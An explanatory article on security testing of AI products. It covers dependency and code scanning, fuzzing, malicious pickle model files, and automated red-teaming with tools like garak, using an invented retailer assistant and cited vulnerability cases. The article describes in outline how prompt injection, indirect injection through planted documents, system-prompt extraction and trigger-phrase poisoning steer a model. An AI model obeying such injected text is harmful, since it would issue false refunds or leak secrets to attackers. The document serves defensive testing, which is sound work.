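# Security testing of AI software over its lifetime: finding vulnerabilities, and testing again after updates

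## What an AI product is made of and what counts as a vulnerability in it

Security testing of AI software is the search for weaknesses that an attacker could use in a product built around an AI model. Most of its methods come from ordinary software security, where engineers have long catalogued flaws, scanned code for them and checked that patches work. Language models complicate this work because a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another, even though no line of code is faulty. The company that makes the model may also replace it while other companies' products depend on it. A test result therefore describes one version of a product on one date, so companies have to test before release and keep testing for as long as people use the product.

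An AI product is a model together with the software, prompts, data, tools and permissions through which people use it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives a good reason for this broad definition: the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a program that can write to a database.

### The layers of a customer-service assistant

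An online retailer, invented here as an example, has a customer-service assistant on its website that uses the company's documents to answer questions and can issue refunds. The retailer's engineers wrote the assistant, but the language model behind it is a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its provider's servers. The retailer calls the model over a network, and the provider can change it.

A customer messages a retailer to say that a kettle arrived broken. The retailer's application code searches the company documents for passages about broken goods. It adds those passages and the customer's message to the system prompt, which holds the engineers' standing instructions, such as the refund rules. The combined text goes to a gateway, a program that holds the access keys for the model and passes requests to the provider. At the provider, an inference server, the software that loads and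 runs a model, feeds the text to the model. The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to use the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. If it returns a tool request, the application code calls the tool, and the permissions on the tool's account limit what the tool can access.

Something can go wrong at every step:

- **Model.** A customer talks the model into ignoring the refund rules. This is prompt injection: text in a user's message or in outside content that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Jailbreaking, a neighbouring term, usually means getting a model to break its safety policies.
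- **Inference server.** According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the widely used server vLLM leaked a memory address when someone sent it an invalid image. The leak cut the guesses an attacker needed to get past a memory protection from four billion to about eight, and with a second flaw the attacker could run code on the machine.
- **Gateway.** A flaw in the check on access keys lets a stranger read the gateway's database.
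- **Application code.** The code displays the model's reply as a web page without cleaning it, so a script hidden in the reply runs in the customer's browser.
- **System prompt.** An engineer has pasted a password into the instructions, and a customer gets the model to repeat it. Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that users can recover a prompt, and to keep secrets out of it.
- **Document search.** A supplier's PDF in the search index contains a hidden line telling the assistant to refund every order in full. Because the attacker never talks to the assistant, the name for this is indirect prompt injection.
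- **Refund tool.** The tool pays whatever amount the request contains, without looking up what the customer paid.
- **Permissions.** The tool's account can also read every customer's address. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, allows an AI system only the permissions that it needs in order to function.

### Code flaws and behavioural weaknesses

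These failures fall into two groups that need to be tested differently. A code flaw is a defect in ordinary software that an attacker can exploit. A given version either has the flaw or does not, and a patch can remove it. A behavioural weakness is a model's tendency to do something insecure on some inputs, with some probability. Developers can make the behaviour rarer or limit the damage, but they can seldom show that it is gone.

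LiteLLM, an open-source gateway of the kind the retailer might use, had a real code flaw. To look up a caller's access key in its database, LiteLLM inserted the key directly into the text of the query, from version 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. An attacker could send a "key" that contained database commands. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases, and security engineers have known about it for almost thirty years. SecurityWeek reported that the query ran before LiteLLM checked whether the caller was allowed in, so the attacker needed no account.

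The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-42208 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Many scanners match a product's components against that catalogue. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is critical. The score estimates how bad a flaw is from factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. An attacker can exploit this one remotely, with little effort, and without an account or any action by a user.

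A flaw with a high score is not always urgent to fix. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first. To decide that, the retailer needs to know whether outsiders can reach its gateway and whether attackers are using the flaw. Attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure, and according to the National Vulnerability Database it is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

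This vulnerability and its fix are both fairly simple to prove. The retailer's engineers check their gateway's version number. If it falls in the affected range, they can send a crafted key to a test copy, and one success proves the vulnerability is present. After the upgrade, they send the same key again. They can also read the corrected query, which passes the key as a separate parameter, and see why the attack no longer works.

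In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the similarity between the two attacks is misleading. In both, the attacker supplies data that the machine treats as an instruction. But a database has a real boundary between instructions and data, and a query with separate parameters enforces it whatever the input. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the refund rules and the supplier's PDF. Developers can mark the outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures don't create a real boundary. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do. If the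 remaining risk is too high, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

It is also hard to define exactly what counts as a behavioural weakness. The instruction "Refund this order in full" is legitimate when it comes from a supervisor but is an attack when it appears in a supplier's PDF. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a paper on the security of models inside AI agents, calls such vulnerabilities "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because the ability to follow plain-language instructions also makes the models useful.

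To test for this, the engineers plant a document with a hidden instruction, ask a question that brings it up in the search, and check whether the assistant requests a refund. They repeat this many times. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester who tries 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one. The tester can therefore only report a success rate for certain wordings, against a certain version of the model, over a certain number of attempts. Settings that make the model give the same reply to the same text do not help much, since an attacker can reword the text.

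Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker and look for failures that nobody listed in advance. It suits behavioural weaknesses because no list of attack wordings is ever complete. A regression test is one that engineers repeat after a change to check that what worked before still works. Replaying the crafted key once may be enough to retest the gateway flaw, but the planted document needs many runs before and after the change to compare how often the attack succeeds.

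### Cases that fall between the two

Some vulnerabilities can be exploited only if the model produces the output an attacker wants and the surrounding code acts on that output without checking it. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 catalogued vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components of AI software. Five researchers worked out by hand how an attacker would exploit each one. In 41 cases, the attack depended on the model's behavior. Another 75 were ordinary flaws in systems that use language models, and the remaining 2,772 had nothing to do with language models.

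Those proportions are a poor guide to how common behavioural weaknesses are, because the databases mostly hold flaws that someone could fix in a particular release, and a collection of open-source components leaves out hosted models. The 41 mixed cases are more useful for showing how behavioural weaknesses and code flaws combine. In one, an attacker could induce an agent in the Langroid framework to write a malicious expression into a field, which the program then evaluated as code. The model's susceptibility to this attack is a behavioural weakness, but the line that evaluates the expression unchecked is a code flaw, and a patch can remove it without changing the model's behaviour. Twenty of the 41 involved generated code or expressions, and seven involved an agent's choice or use of a tool, as with the retailer's refunds. The mixed cases also tend to be serious, with 51.2% rated critical,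 a larger share than in any of the comparison sets.

The engineers cannot guarantee that the assistant's model will never request a false refund, but they can make the refund tool check the order and the amount. They can test that check like any other code, by sending bad requests to the tool without going through the model.

People disagree about whether a weakness in a model should have a CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the CVE catalogue exists to track discrete, fixable flaws, and that a model which yields to a hostile prompt is doing what its training made it do. It attributes the flaw to the application that exposed the model without controls. NVIDIA allows one grey area, a model deliberately poisoned during training, because people can identify and avoid the specific bad file. The CVE Board's working group on AI similarly found that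 most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

The argument is sound for weaknesses that all models share, where an identifier would add little. But the rules are looser than NVIDIA's summary of them, and they leave much to the judgement of whoever assigns the identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, which could describe much of what models do. The rules also forbid refusing an identifier solely because the technology is AI. However, they advise against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, and a filter for hostile prompts is usually such a technique.

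Organisations differ in what they treat as a vulnerability. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a catalogue entry for applications that build prompts unsafely, lists a case at the software company GitLab in which prompt injection could extract the contents of a private issue. That case has a CVE and a set of fixed versions. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and sends reports of them to other channels. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 91% of the system-level vulnerabilities in those policies were eligible for reporting, but that the policies were far less consistent about weaknesses in AI features. AI also has no widely accepted scheme for classifying weaknesses comparable to those for ordinary software, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence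 Systems* (2026).

OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVEs to problems on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install. If the retailer's model came from OpenAI, a scanner that matches components against the CVE catalogue would probably find nothing about the model or the server that runs it, but that wouldn't be evidence that either was secure.

### Who controls the product, and what changes it

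ETSI divides the life of an AI system into secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. For the assistant, the retailer decides during design whether a language model should be able to issue refunds, and no later choice affects the risk as much. Development covers writing the assistant and running the first tests, and deployment makes it available to customers. Maintenance lasts for most of the product's life. At retirement the retailer deletes the data and configuration, and should cancel the keys. The model's life began before the retailer first used it, when its provider collected the data, trained the model and packaged it.

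The model provider controls the model, the inference server and the timing of changes to both. The product developer controls the application code, the system prompt, the refund tool and the choice of gateway. The operator, who runs the product, controls its settings, its permissions and the documents it searches. The retailer is both product developer and operator. If it had bought the assistant from a software company, it would be only the operator, and would depend on that company and the model provider for most of its security. ETSI adds the data custodian, who looks after the permissions and integrity of data. At the retailer, this is probably the support staff who edit the help pages, and they may not know that text they paste into a page can steer the assistant.

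A new release of the application code is the most visible change to the product, but many others matter:

- the provider updates the model, perhaps under the same name;
- an engineer upgrades the gateway or rewords the system prompt;
- someone adds documents to the search index;
- a manager raises the refund limit, or the engineers connect another tool.

New documents can arrive every day without anyone thinking of them as an update. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests, but its standard does not define "major". A product can also become less secure without changing, if attackers find a better technique.

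Compliance evidence is the set of records a company offers to show that a stated version of its product meets a legal or contractual requirement. If a retailer tests its AI assistant in March and the provider replaces the underlying model in April, the test report covers only the March version.

No single testing method covers every layer. The dependency scan in the table below compares component versions with the CVE catalogue, and the code scan searches source code for dangerous patterns. The behavioural scanner sends many attack prompts and scores the replies automatically. In the penetration test, a person attacks the running system with the owner's permission.

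| Layer | Who can change it | Test methods that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Behavioural scanner, red teaming |
| Inference server | Model provider | The provider's own scans and penetration tests; the retailer sees only what the provider shares |
| Gateway | Retailer, through upgrades | Dependency scan, penetration test |
| Application code | Retailer | Code scan, dependency scan, penetration test |
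| System prompt | Retailer | Human review, behavioural scanner, red teaming |
| Document search | Retailer, and anyone whose text enters the index | Access tests, red teaming with planted documents |
| Refund tool | Retailer | Code scan, direct tests with bad requests, red teaming through the assistant |
| Permissions | Retailer | Configuration review, penetration test |

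## Listing the components and scanning code, dependencies and model files

Engineers can only scan what they know is in a product, so the retailer starts by listing everything in its assistant. Automated tools can then compare the list with catalogues of known vulnerabilities, search the source code for mistakes, probe the running service and inspect model files. These tools mostly find code flaws.

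### The inventory

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It gives each component's name, version and supplier, and an identifier that vulnerability databases also use. It also records which components depend on which others, and often includes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Engineers normally generate the SBOM with a tool each time they build the product, in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

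An ordinary SBOM for the assistant would list the gateway and the code libraries, but not the model, the system prompt or the refund tool's permissions. Both formats now have fields for models and datasets, and the retailer can record the prompt and permissions alongside them.

Suppose that the document search relies on a small model that the engineers downloaded and run themselves. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that the software can find passages with similar meanings. The AI part of the inventory would then look like this:

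| Entry | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider's exact name for the model, the settings, and the dates of use |
| Search model | Where the file came from, its format, and a hash of the weights |
| Datasets | What the search model's publisher discloses about its training data; which documents are in the index and who can edit them |
| System prompt | The full text, with a version number |
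| Refund tool | Its version, the inputs it accepts, and the permissions on its account |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. The engineers can use a hash of the weights file to confirm that they are still running the search model they tested. They can't do this for the hosted model, because they have only its name and not its weights file.

When listing components, engineers most easily miss the ones that nobody at the company chose. The security company Check Point warned that many platforms and internal tools have the LiteLLM gateway built in, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, so an organisation may be running LiteLLM without having set it up. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments they monitor, Help Net Security reported in *CISA sounds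 alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). If the retailer uses LiteLLM, it also depends on Starlette, the small Python framework that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests.

An SBOM tool that reads only the engineers' own list of requirements would miss Starlette, but one that examines everything installed in the finished product would find it. Even that tool would usually miss code that developers copied from another project, because a copied file has no package name or version of its own.

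### Matching versions against known vulnerabilities

A dependency scanner compares the inventory with databases of known vulnerabilities. Suppose that the retailer runs LiteLLM 1.83.7, the release that fixed the SQL injection flaw. The scanner works in five steps:

1. It reads the SBOM or the installed packages and finds LiteLLM 1.83.7.
2. It translates the name into the form that each database uses. GitLab files LiteLLM under its name in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, uses an older scheme that combines a vendor's name with a product's. If the translation fails, the scanner finds no match and may give no warning.
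3. It retrieves the advisories for that name, each of which gives a range of affected versions. For CVE-2026-59822, GitLab gives every version before 1.84.0.
4. It compares the version numbers. Since 1.83.7 is earlier than 1.84.0, the gateway is affected.
5. It reports the flaw, its severity score and the first version that contains the fix.

The scanner never attacks the gateway. CVE-2026-59822 lets a stranger with an invented access token reach the tools connected to LiteLLM, and the scanner would report it even if the retailer had blocked all outside access to that part of the gateway. Most scanners would also report an old version that the engineers had repaired by hand, because its version number is still in the affected range.

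Scan results go out of date quickly. NVD published *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026) on 8 July 2026. A scanner that relied on that database would have missed this flaw on 7 July and reported it on 9 July, even though nobody had changed the gateway.

The method also depends on somebody creating a database entry. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers, had a critical flaw that stayed out of the CVE catalogue for ten weeks after its developers released a fix. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack that takes three requests and no password. The first request uploads a model file that declares far more data than it contains. The second makes Ollama create a model from the file. Ollama reads the declared amount, so it also copies whatever follows the real data in the computer's memory. The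 third makes Ollama send the finished model to a server that the attacker controls. The copied memory may include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations.

Cyera's Dor Attias reported this to Ollama on 2 February 2026, according to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. Ollama released the fix on 24 February in version 0.17.1, but the release notes described new features and did not mention security, as Mondoo's *Three Ollama CVEs* points out. Two days after the release, Attias warned Ollama that an unlabelled fix would leave operators exposed. Attias asked MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, for an identifier on 2 March and again on 26 March, and received no reply. In late April Attias turned to Echo, a company that can also assign identifiers, and Echo assigned one within two days. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), was published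 on 4 May.

Until then, an operator could have scanned a perfect inventory every day without finding the vulnerability. Security teams that relied on automatic detection could not identify the affected machines, according to Echo's account in @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026). Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet, though some may already have had the fix. According to the CVE record, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and many operators change that setting. Cyera instead blames the default settings for the exposure.

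An operator who installed every Ollama release promptly would have been safe without knowing why. But installing new releases promptly can also be dangerous, and the clearest example involves a security scanner. On 19 March 2026, attackers took over the release process of Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, and published versions that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to an exact version. The compromised scanner apparently ran where it could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM releases.

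On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, where they stayed available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that even a project that didn't directly depend on LiteLLM could have received one of these versions if another component installed the latest release.

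A dependency scanner would have had no entry to match during those 40 minutes. Scanning LiteLLM's public source code would also have found nothing, because the attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and never changed the source. It is more useful to compare the installed package with the source it was supposedly built from, as LiteLLM's team later did for earlier releases. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies.

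LiteLLM's developers now also plan to wait before adopting new versions of any package. Waiting gives other people time to notice a malicious release, but it also delays security fixes. In March 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of the public advisory, according to Help Net Security. The retailer could install security fixes at once and delay other updates, but only if developers label their security fixes, which Ollama's developers did not do.

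### Reading the source code

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. A simple tool searches for calls to functions known to be dangerous. A more advanced one marks each place where outside data enters the program and each operation that could do harm, then works out whether the data can reach those operations unchecked. Such tools are good at finding flaws like LiteLLM's SQL injection, and can find them before anyone has assigned a CVE.

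This is useful when developers copy code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced a series of flaws across several inference servers to copied code. In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages over the network with `recv_pyobj`, which loads each message as a pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. The connection required no password, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server.

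The researchers then found nearly the same code in other projects. One file in the inference server SGLang began with a comment saying that its authors had adapted it from vLLM, and it had the same flaw. The developers of Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. The projects responded in different ways, and this was the position when Oligo published its findings in November 2025:

| Project | Identifier | Status in November 2025 |
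|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024; JSON, a plain data format, replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Avoided by default, through a switch to a newer engine |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in 0.18.2, which checks that messages are authentic |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed; another data format replaced pickle |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | Unpatched |
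| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |

A dependency scanner that knew about the vLLM flaw would not have reported SGLang, because the copied file was not a dependency. A static rule that flags every use of `recv_pyobj` on a network connection would have found both flaws. Such a rule also raises false alarms, because the call may be harmless on a connection that only trusted machines can reach, and the source code may not show which machines can reach it.

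A version number may not be enough to tell whether a product is vulnerable, as the vLLM entry shows. Oligo counts that flaw as fixed, but The Hacker News reported that the developers had left it in the old engine and made a newer engine the default. An operator who switched back to the old engine would have reintroduced the flaw, so an inventory should record such settings as well as versions.

Static analysis is much weaker when the mistake is a missing or faulty permission check, because the code may contain no dangerous operation to search for. Several of the flaws that researchers found in LiteLLM in 2026 were of this type:

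| Flaw | What LiteLLM did not properly check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | Whether a user who asked it to start a program was an administrator | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Whether a user who changed its configuration was an administrator | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47102 | Whether users were allowed to change their own role | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-47101 | Whether a new access key had wider permissions than its owner | 1.83.14 |
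| CVE-2026-59822 | Whether an access token was genuine | 1.84.0 |

None of these flaws is related to how language models work. Check Point, which reported CVE-2026-35029, told ITPro that the flaw belonged to a well-understood class of error (*LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*). The consequences are worse in a gateway than in most software, because a gateway holds the access keys for every model provider the organisation uses.

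Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains how two of these errors combined. An ordinary LiteLLM user can create access keys and give each one a list of permitted functions, which is supposed to narrow what the key can do. But when a user's role did not allow a request, LiteLLM still allowed it if the key's list did. A user could therefore create a key that permitted everything and use it to reach the function for editing user accounts. That function let people edit any field in their own records, so the user could set their role to administrator.

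Engineers can write a static rule that finds any administrative function that doesn't call a permission check. That rule would have missed the error in the key's list, because LiteLLM did perform a check there, but its logic was wrong. To detect the error, a tool would need information about what the list was for. The repair also took a lot of work, because the same unchecked field appeared in several functions that create or change keys. The complete fix was released on 25 April, more than two months after Obsidian's report on 19 February.

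Obsidian's chain included a third flaw, CVE-2026-40217, that a static tool could more easily have flagged. LiteLLM let administrators upload Python code to filter messages and ran that code with Python's `exec` function. In one place, the developers tried to make this safe by searching the uploaded code for forbidden patterns. Researchers at X41 D-Sec got past the search with code that rewrote itself as it ran, so the forbidden text never appeared in the upload. A warning about `exec` would have been correct, but the developers already knew that the feature ran code and needed to know whether their restrictions held.

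Attackers have used several of LiteLLM's flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. CISA added the SQL injection flaw on 8 May 2026 with a deadline three days later, according to NVD. It added CVE-2026-42271 on 8 June, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), and CVE-2026-59822 on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Both are among the permission and authentication errors in the table.

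A flaw's listing in the catalogue is good evidence that attackers are using it, but the lack of a listing is only weak evidence that they are not. Attackers exploited the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. On 27 April, the security company Sysdig described the attacks, eleven days before CISA listed the flaw.

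### Testing the software while it runs

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs. A fuzzer typically starts with a valid input, such as a small model file, changes a few bytes and gives the result to the program. If the altered file makes the program run code that earlier files did not reach, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. It repeats this thousands or millions of times and records the inputs that make the program crash or hang.

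Fuzzing suits code that reads complicated files, where a developer may have trusted a number in the file without checking it. The Ollama flaw is an example, since the attack depends on changing the declared size of a block of data. A fuzzer that detected only crashes could have missed it, because Ollama could copy the extra memory into the new model without raising an error. The engineers would have needed to run the fuzzer with a memory checker, which stops the program as soon as it reads outside the space set aside for the data. They would also have needed the fuzzer to make Ollama convert the file, not just open it, because the faulty code was in the conversion step.

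Fuzzers are poor at finding permission errors because they don't flag a normal reply as a failure unless an engineer has specified which replies are wrong. When LiteLLM let an ordinary user become an administrator, it returned a normal reply rather than crashing.

Scanners for running services connect to a live system over the network, identify the software from its replies and try known attacks or common passwords. They can find problems that don't appear in the source code or the SBOM. For example, Wiz found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default access key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). A gateway can have this problem even if it runs the newest version and has no known flaws.

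Scans from outside are less reliable for finding out which versions people run. In May 2025, while attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Langflow, the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,156 exposed servers running it. *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that 360 of them appeared to run a vulnerable version, but 509 showed no version. Even if every displayed version was accurate, the number of vulnerable servers could have been anywhere from 360 to 869. Oligo's researchers had a similar difficulty with ShadowMQ. They found thousands of exposed connections using the same messaging software as the vulnerable servers, but could not tell from that which ones would load a pickle from an unknown sender.

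The scanner needs to log in to find permission errors. The retailer's engineers can give it two accounts on a test copy of the gateway, one for an administrator and one for an ordinary user. The scanner records every request the administrator can make, then repeats each one with the ordinary user's key. If an administrative request succeeds with that key, the engineers have found a flaw like CVE-2026-35029. Check Point recommends this kind of check, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that it advised LiteLLM's users to confirm "that users with limited roles are actually limited".

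That test would not automatically have found the key with too many permissions, because an attacker first had to create the key with an unusual list, and someone would have had to think of testing that. The engineers must also decide in advance what each role is allowed to do, because the scanner cannot otherwise distinguish a permitted action from a violation.

Even a thorough test of one component can miss a flaw that arises when two components are combined. Exploiting CVE-2026-42271 at first seemed to require a valid access key. Help Net Security reported that researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed an attacker could exploit it without a key by combining it with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette. A retailer that had left Starlette out of its inventory would have underestimated how dangerous the flaw in its gateway was.

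### Scanning model files

The search model the retailer downloaded poses a different risk, because opening some model files can run an attacker's code. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and the PyTorch machine-learning library uses it in its common `.pt` and `.pth` files. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file.

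Those instructions normally call functions that rebuild tensors, which are blocks of numbers, but an attacker can write a model file whose instructions call `os.system` instead. This Python function runs a command on the computer, such as one that downloads the attacker's program. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model. The model may then work normally, giving the engineers no reason to suspect an attack.

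Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, removes this route. A safetensors file begins with a list of tensors, giving each one's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest is the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a program that reads it correctly has nothing to execute. However, some models come with Python files that the user must run before the model will work, and safetensors does not protect against malicious code in those files.

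Scanners for pickle files read a file's instructions without executing them and list the functions it would import. Some scanners reject files that use functions on a forbidden list, such as `os.system`, but they miss dangerous functions that are not on the list. Others reject any file that uses a function outside a permitted list, which is safer but also blocks harmless models that use unusual functions.

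*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu et al., 2025) measured how easily attackers can evade existing scanners. The researchers found 133 functions that attackers could use in a malicious pickle, and 89% of these got past even the best scanner they tested. They also found 22 ways that five AI frameworks load pickles, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. The 89% applies to attacks designed to evade scanners. The miss rate for malicious files that people actually upload could be much lower, since many attackers make less effort to avoid detection.

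In *PickleBall*, Kellas and colleagues (2025) studied the drawbacks of stricter rules. They found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that loaders with a restrictive list of permitted functions could not open 15% of those. Their own tool analyses the software library that belongs to a model to work out which functions its files legitimately need. It blocked every malicious file in their test set and correctly loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. The retailer has only one search model to approve, so its engineers could investigate a false alarm by hand, but a company that loads thousands of models would find that error rate much harder to manage.

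The retailer should use a safetensors version of the model where one exists, which avoids most of this difficulty. But a file without executable code can still be used in an attack, as the Ollama flaw shows. Ollama reads models in GGUF, a format that stores weights and a description of them. The malicious file declared a false size, which Ollama's code used without checking. The fix compares the declared size with the real size of the file before reading. A file scanner could make the same comparison, but only after somebody had thought of that trick. The software that reads the files therefore needs updates and fuzzing too, whichever format the retailer chooses.

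Scanning a model file cannot show that its weights are free of poisoned behaviour. Suppose someone trained the search model to rank one supplier's documents first whenever a question contains a certain phrase. That behaviour would be spread across millions of numbers, with the same format and shapes as in an unpoisoned model, and the file would contain no forbidden function or false size. Engineers cannot generally work out everything a model will do by looking at its weights, so a file scanner has no reliable pattern to search for.

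If a model file's hash matches the one on the publisher's website, the engineers know that they have the file the publisher intended to release, but the model is still poisoned if the publisher's training data was. A scanner can use hashes to recognise files already identified as malicious, but a little more training would change a file's hash. The engineers can also look for poisoned behaviour by running the model on many inputs, although they may never try the phrase that triggers it.

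### AI systems that audit source code

Language models can now do part of the work that static analysis does badly. A conventional tool follows rules about dangerous functions and how data moves through the code. A language model can also use comments, function names and documentation to infer what the developers meant the code to do. For example, it could infer that LiteLLM's list of permitted functions was supposed to restrict a key, and flag the part of the code that used the list to grant access.

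Vulnhuntr, an early tool released by the security company Protect AI in October 2024, found flaws in AI software. It gives a language model the parts of a Python program that handle outside requests, then supplies more code as the model requests it, until the model has traced the incoming data to an operation that might do harm. Protect AI reported more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in popular open-source projects. One let an attacker run code on servers hosting RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model. Models have become far better at reading and writing code since then.

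An AI auditor can also search for variants of a known flaw. While studying how Langflow's developers had repaired one flaw, the researcher Aviral Srivastava found the same kind of mistake in another part of the program. This second flaw was the one that attackers exploited within 20 hours. An engineer can give a model the description of a repaired flaw and the code that repaired it, and ask it to look for the same mistake elsewhere. This approach would have suited ShadowMQ well, because so much of the code was nearly identical.

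The retailer's engineers should still treat each finding as a lead to check, since a model can describe a convincing attack that does not work. They can run the proposed attack against a test copy of the gateway, and if it succeeds, they have the same kind of proof a human researcher would provide. A report with no findings is much weaker evidence, because the model may have overlooked a file or might find something on a second run that it missed on the first. The list of confirmed flaws from a tool like Vulnhuntr does not show how many it missed.

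Attackers can use the same methods on any open-source component. Michael Clark of Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and now take hours, a change he attributes to AI. The LiteLLM and Langflow cases do not prove that AI was the cause, but they show that a retailer that scans its gateway once a month could learn of a flaw weeks after attackers have started to use it. Faster scanning also gives engineers more findings to sort through before deciding what to fix.

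## Probing a model's behaviour with automated scanners

The retailer could fix every known flaw in its gateway and still have an assistant that refunds anyone who asks in the right way. Engineers can look for weaknesses of this kind with a behavioural scanner, which works in five steps:

1. The scanner takes attack prompts from a list, or has a language model write them.
2. It sends each prompt to the target, usually more than once because the replies vary.
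3. It records the replies.
4. An evaluator, which can be a rule, a model or a person, decides whether each attack succeeded.
5. The scanner adds up the evaluator's labels. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the evaluator labels successful.

A scan carried out mostly by models involves three of them, according to NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026): the target, the adversarial model that writes the attacks and the grader that judges the replies. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found that four popular tools had this same basic structure and that their evaluators often mislabelled replies.

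### How garak works

NVIDIA maintains garak, a free scanner with more than 190 probes. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a tool that finds the computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak does something similar with prompts. It has four main parts:

- A **generator** connects garak to the target, which can be anything that takes in text and returns text.
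- A **probe** contains the attack prompts for one kind of weakness, or the code that writes them.
- A **buff** changes the prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing, translating or encoding them.
- A **detector** checks each reply for the failure that the probe was trying to cause.

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a prompt can make the assistant return a script that would run in a customer's browser. An engineer gives garak the address of a test copy and selects the probes for web injection. Garak sends each prompt five times by default and saves the prompt and its replies in a record called an attempt. The detector then searches each reply for a script. At the end, garak prints the number of replies that passed and the total. It saves every attempt in one file and the successful attacks in another, the hit log, which is the best place to start reading.

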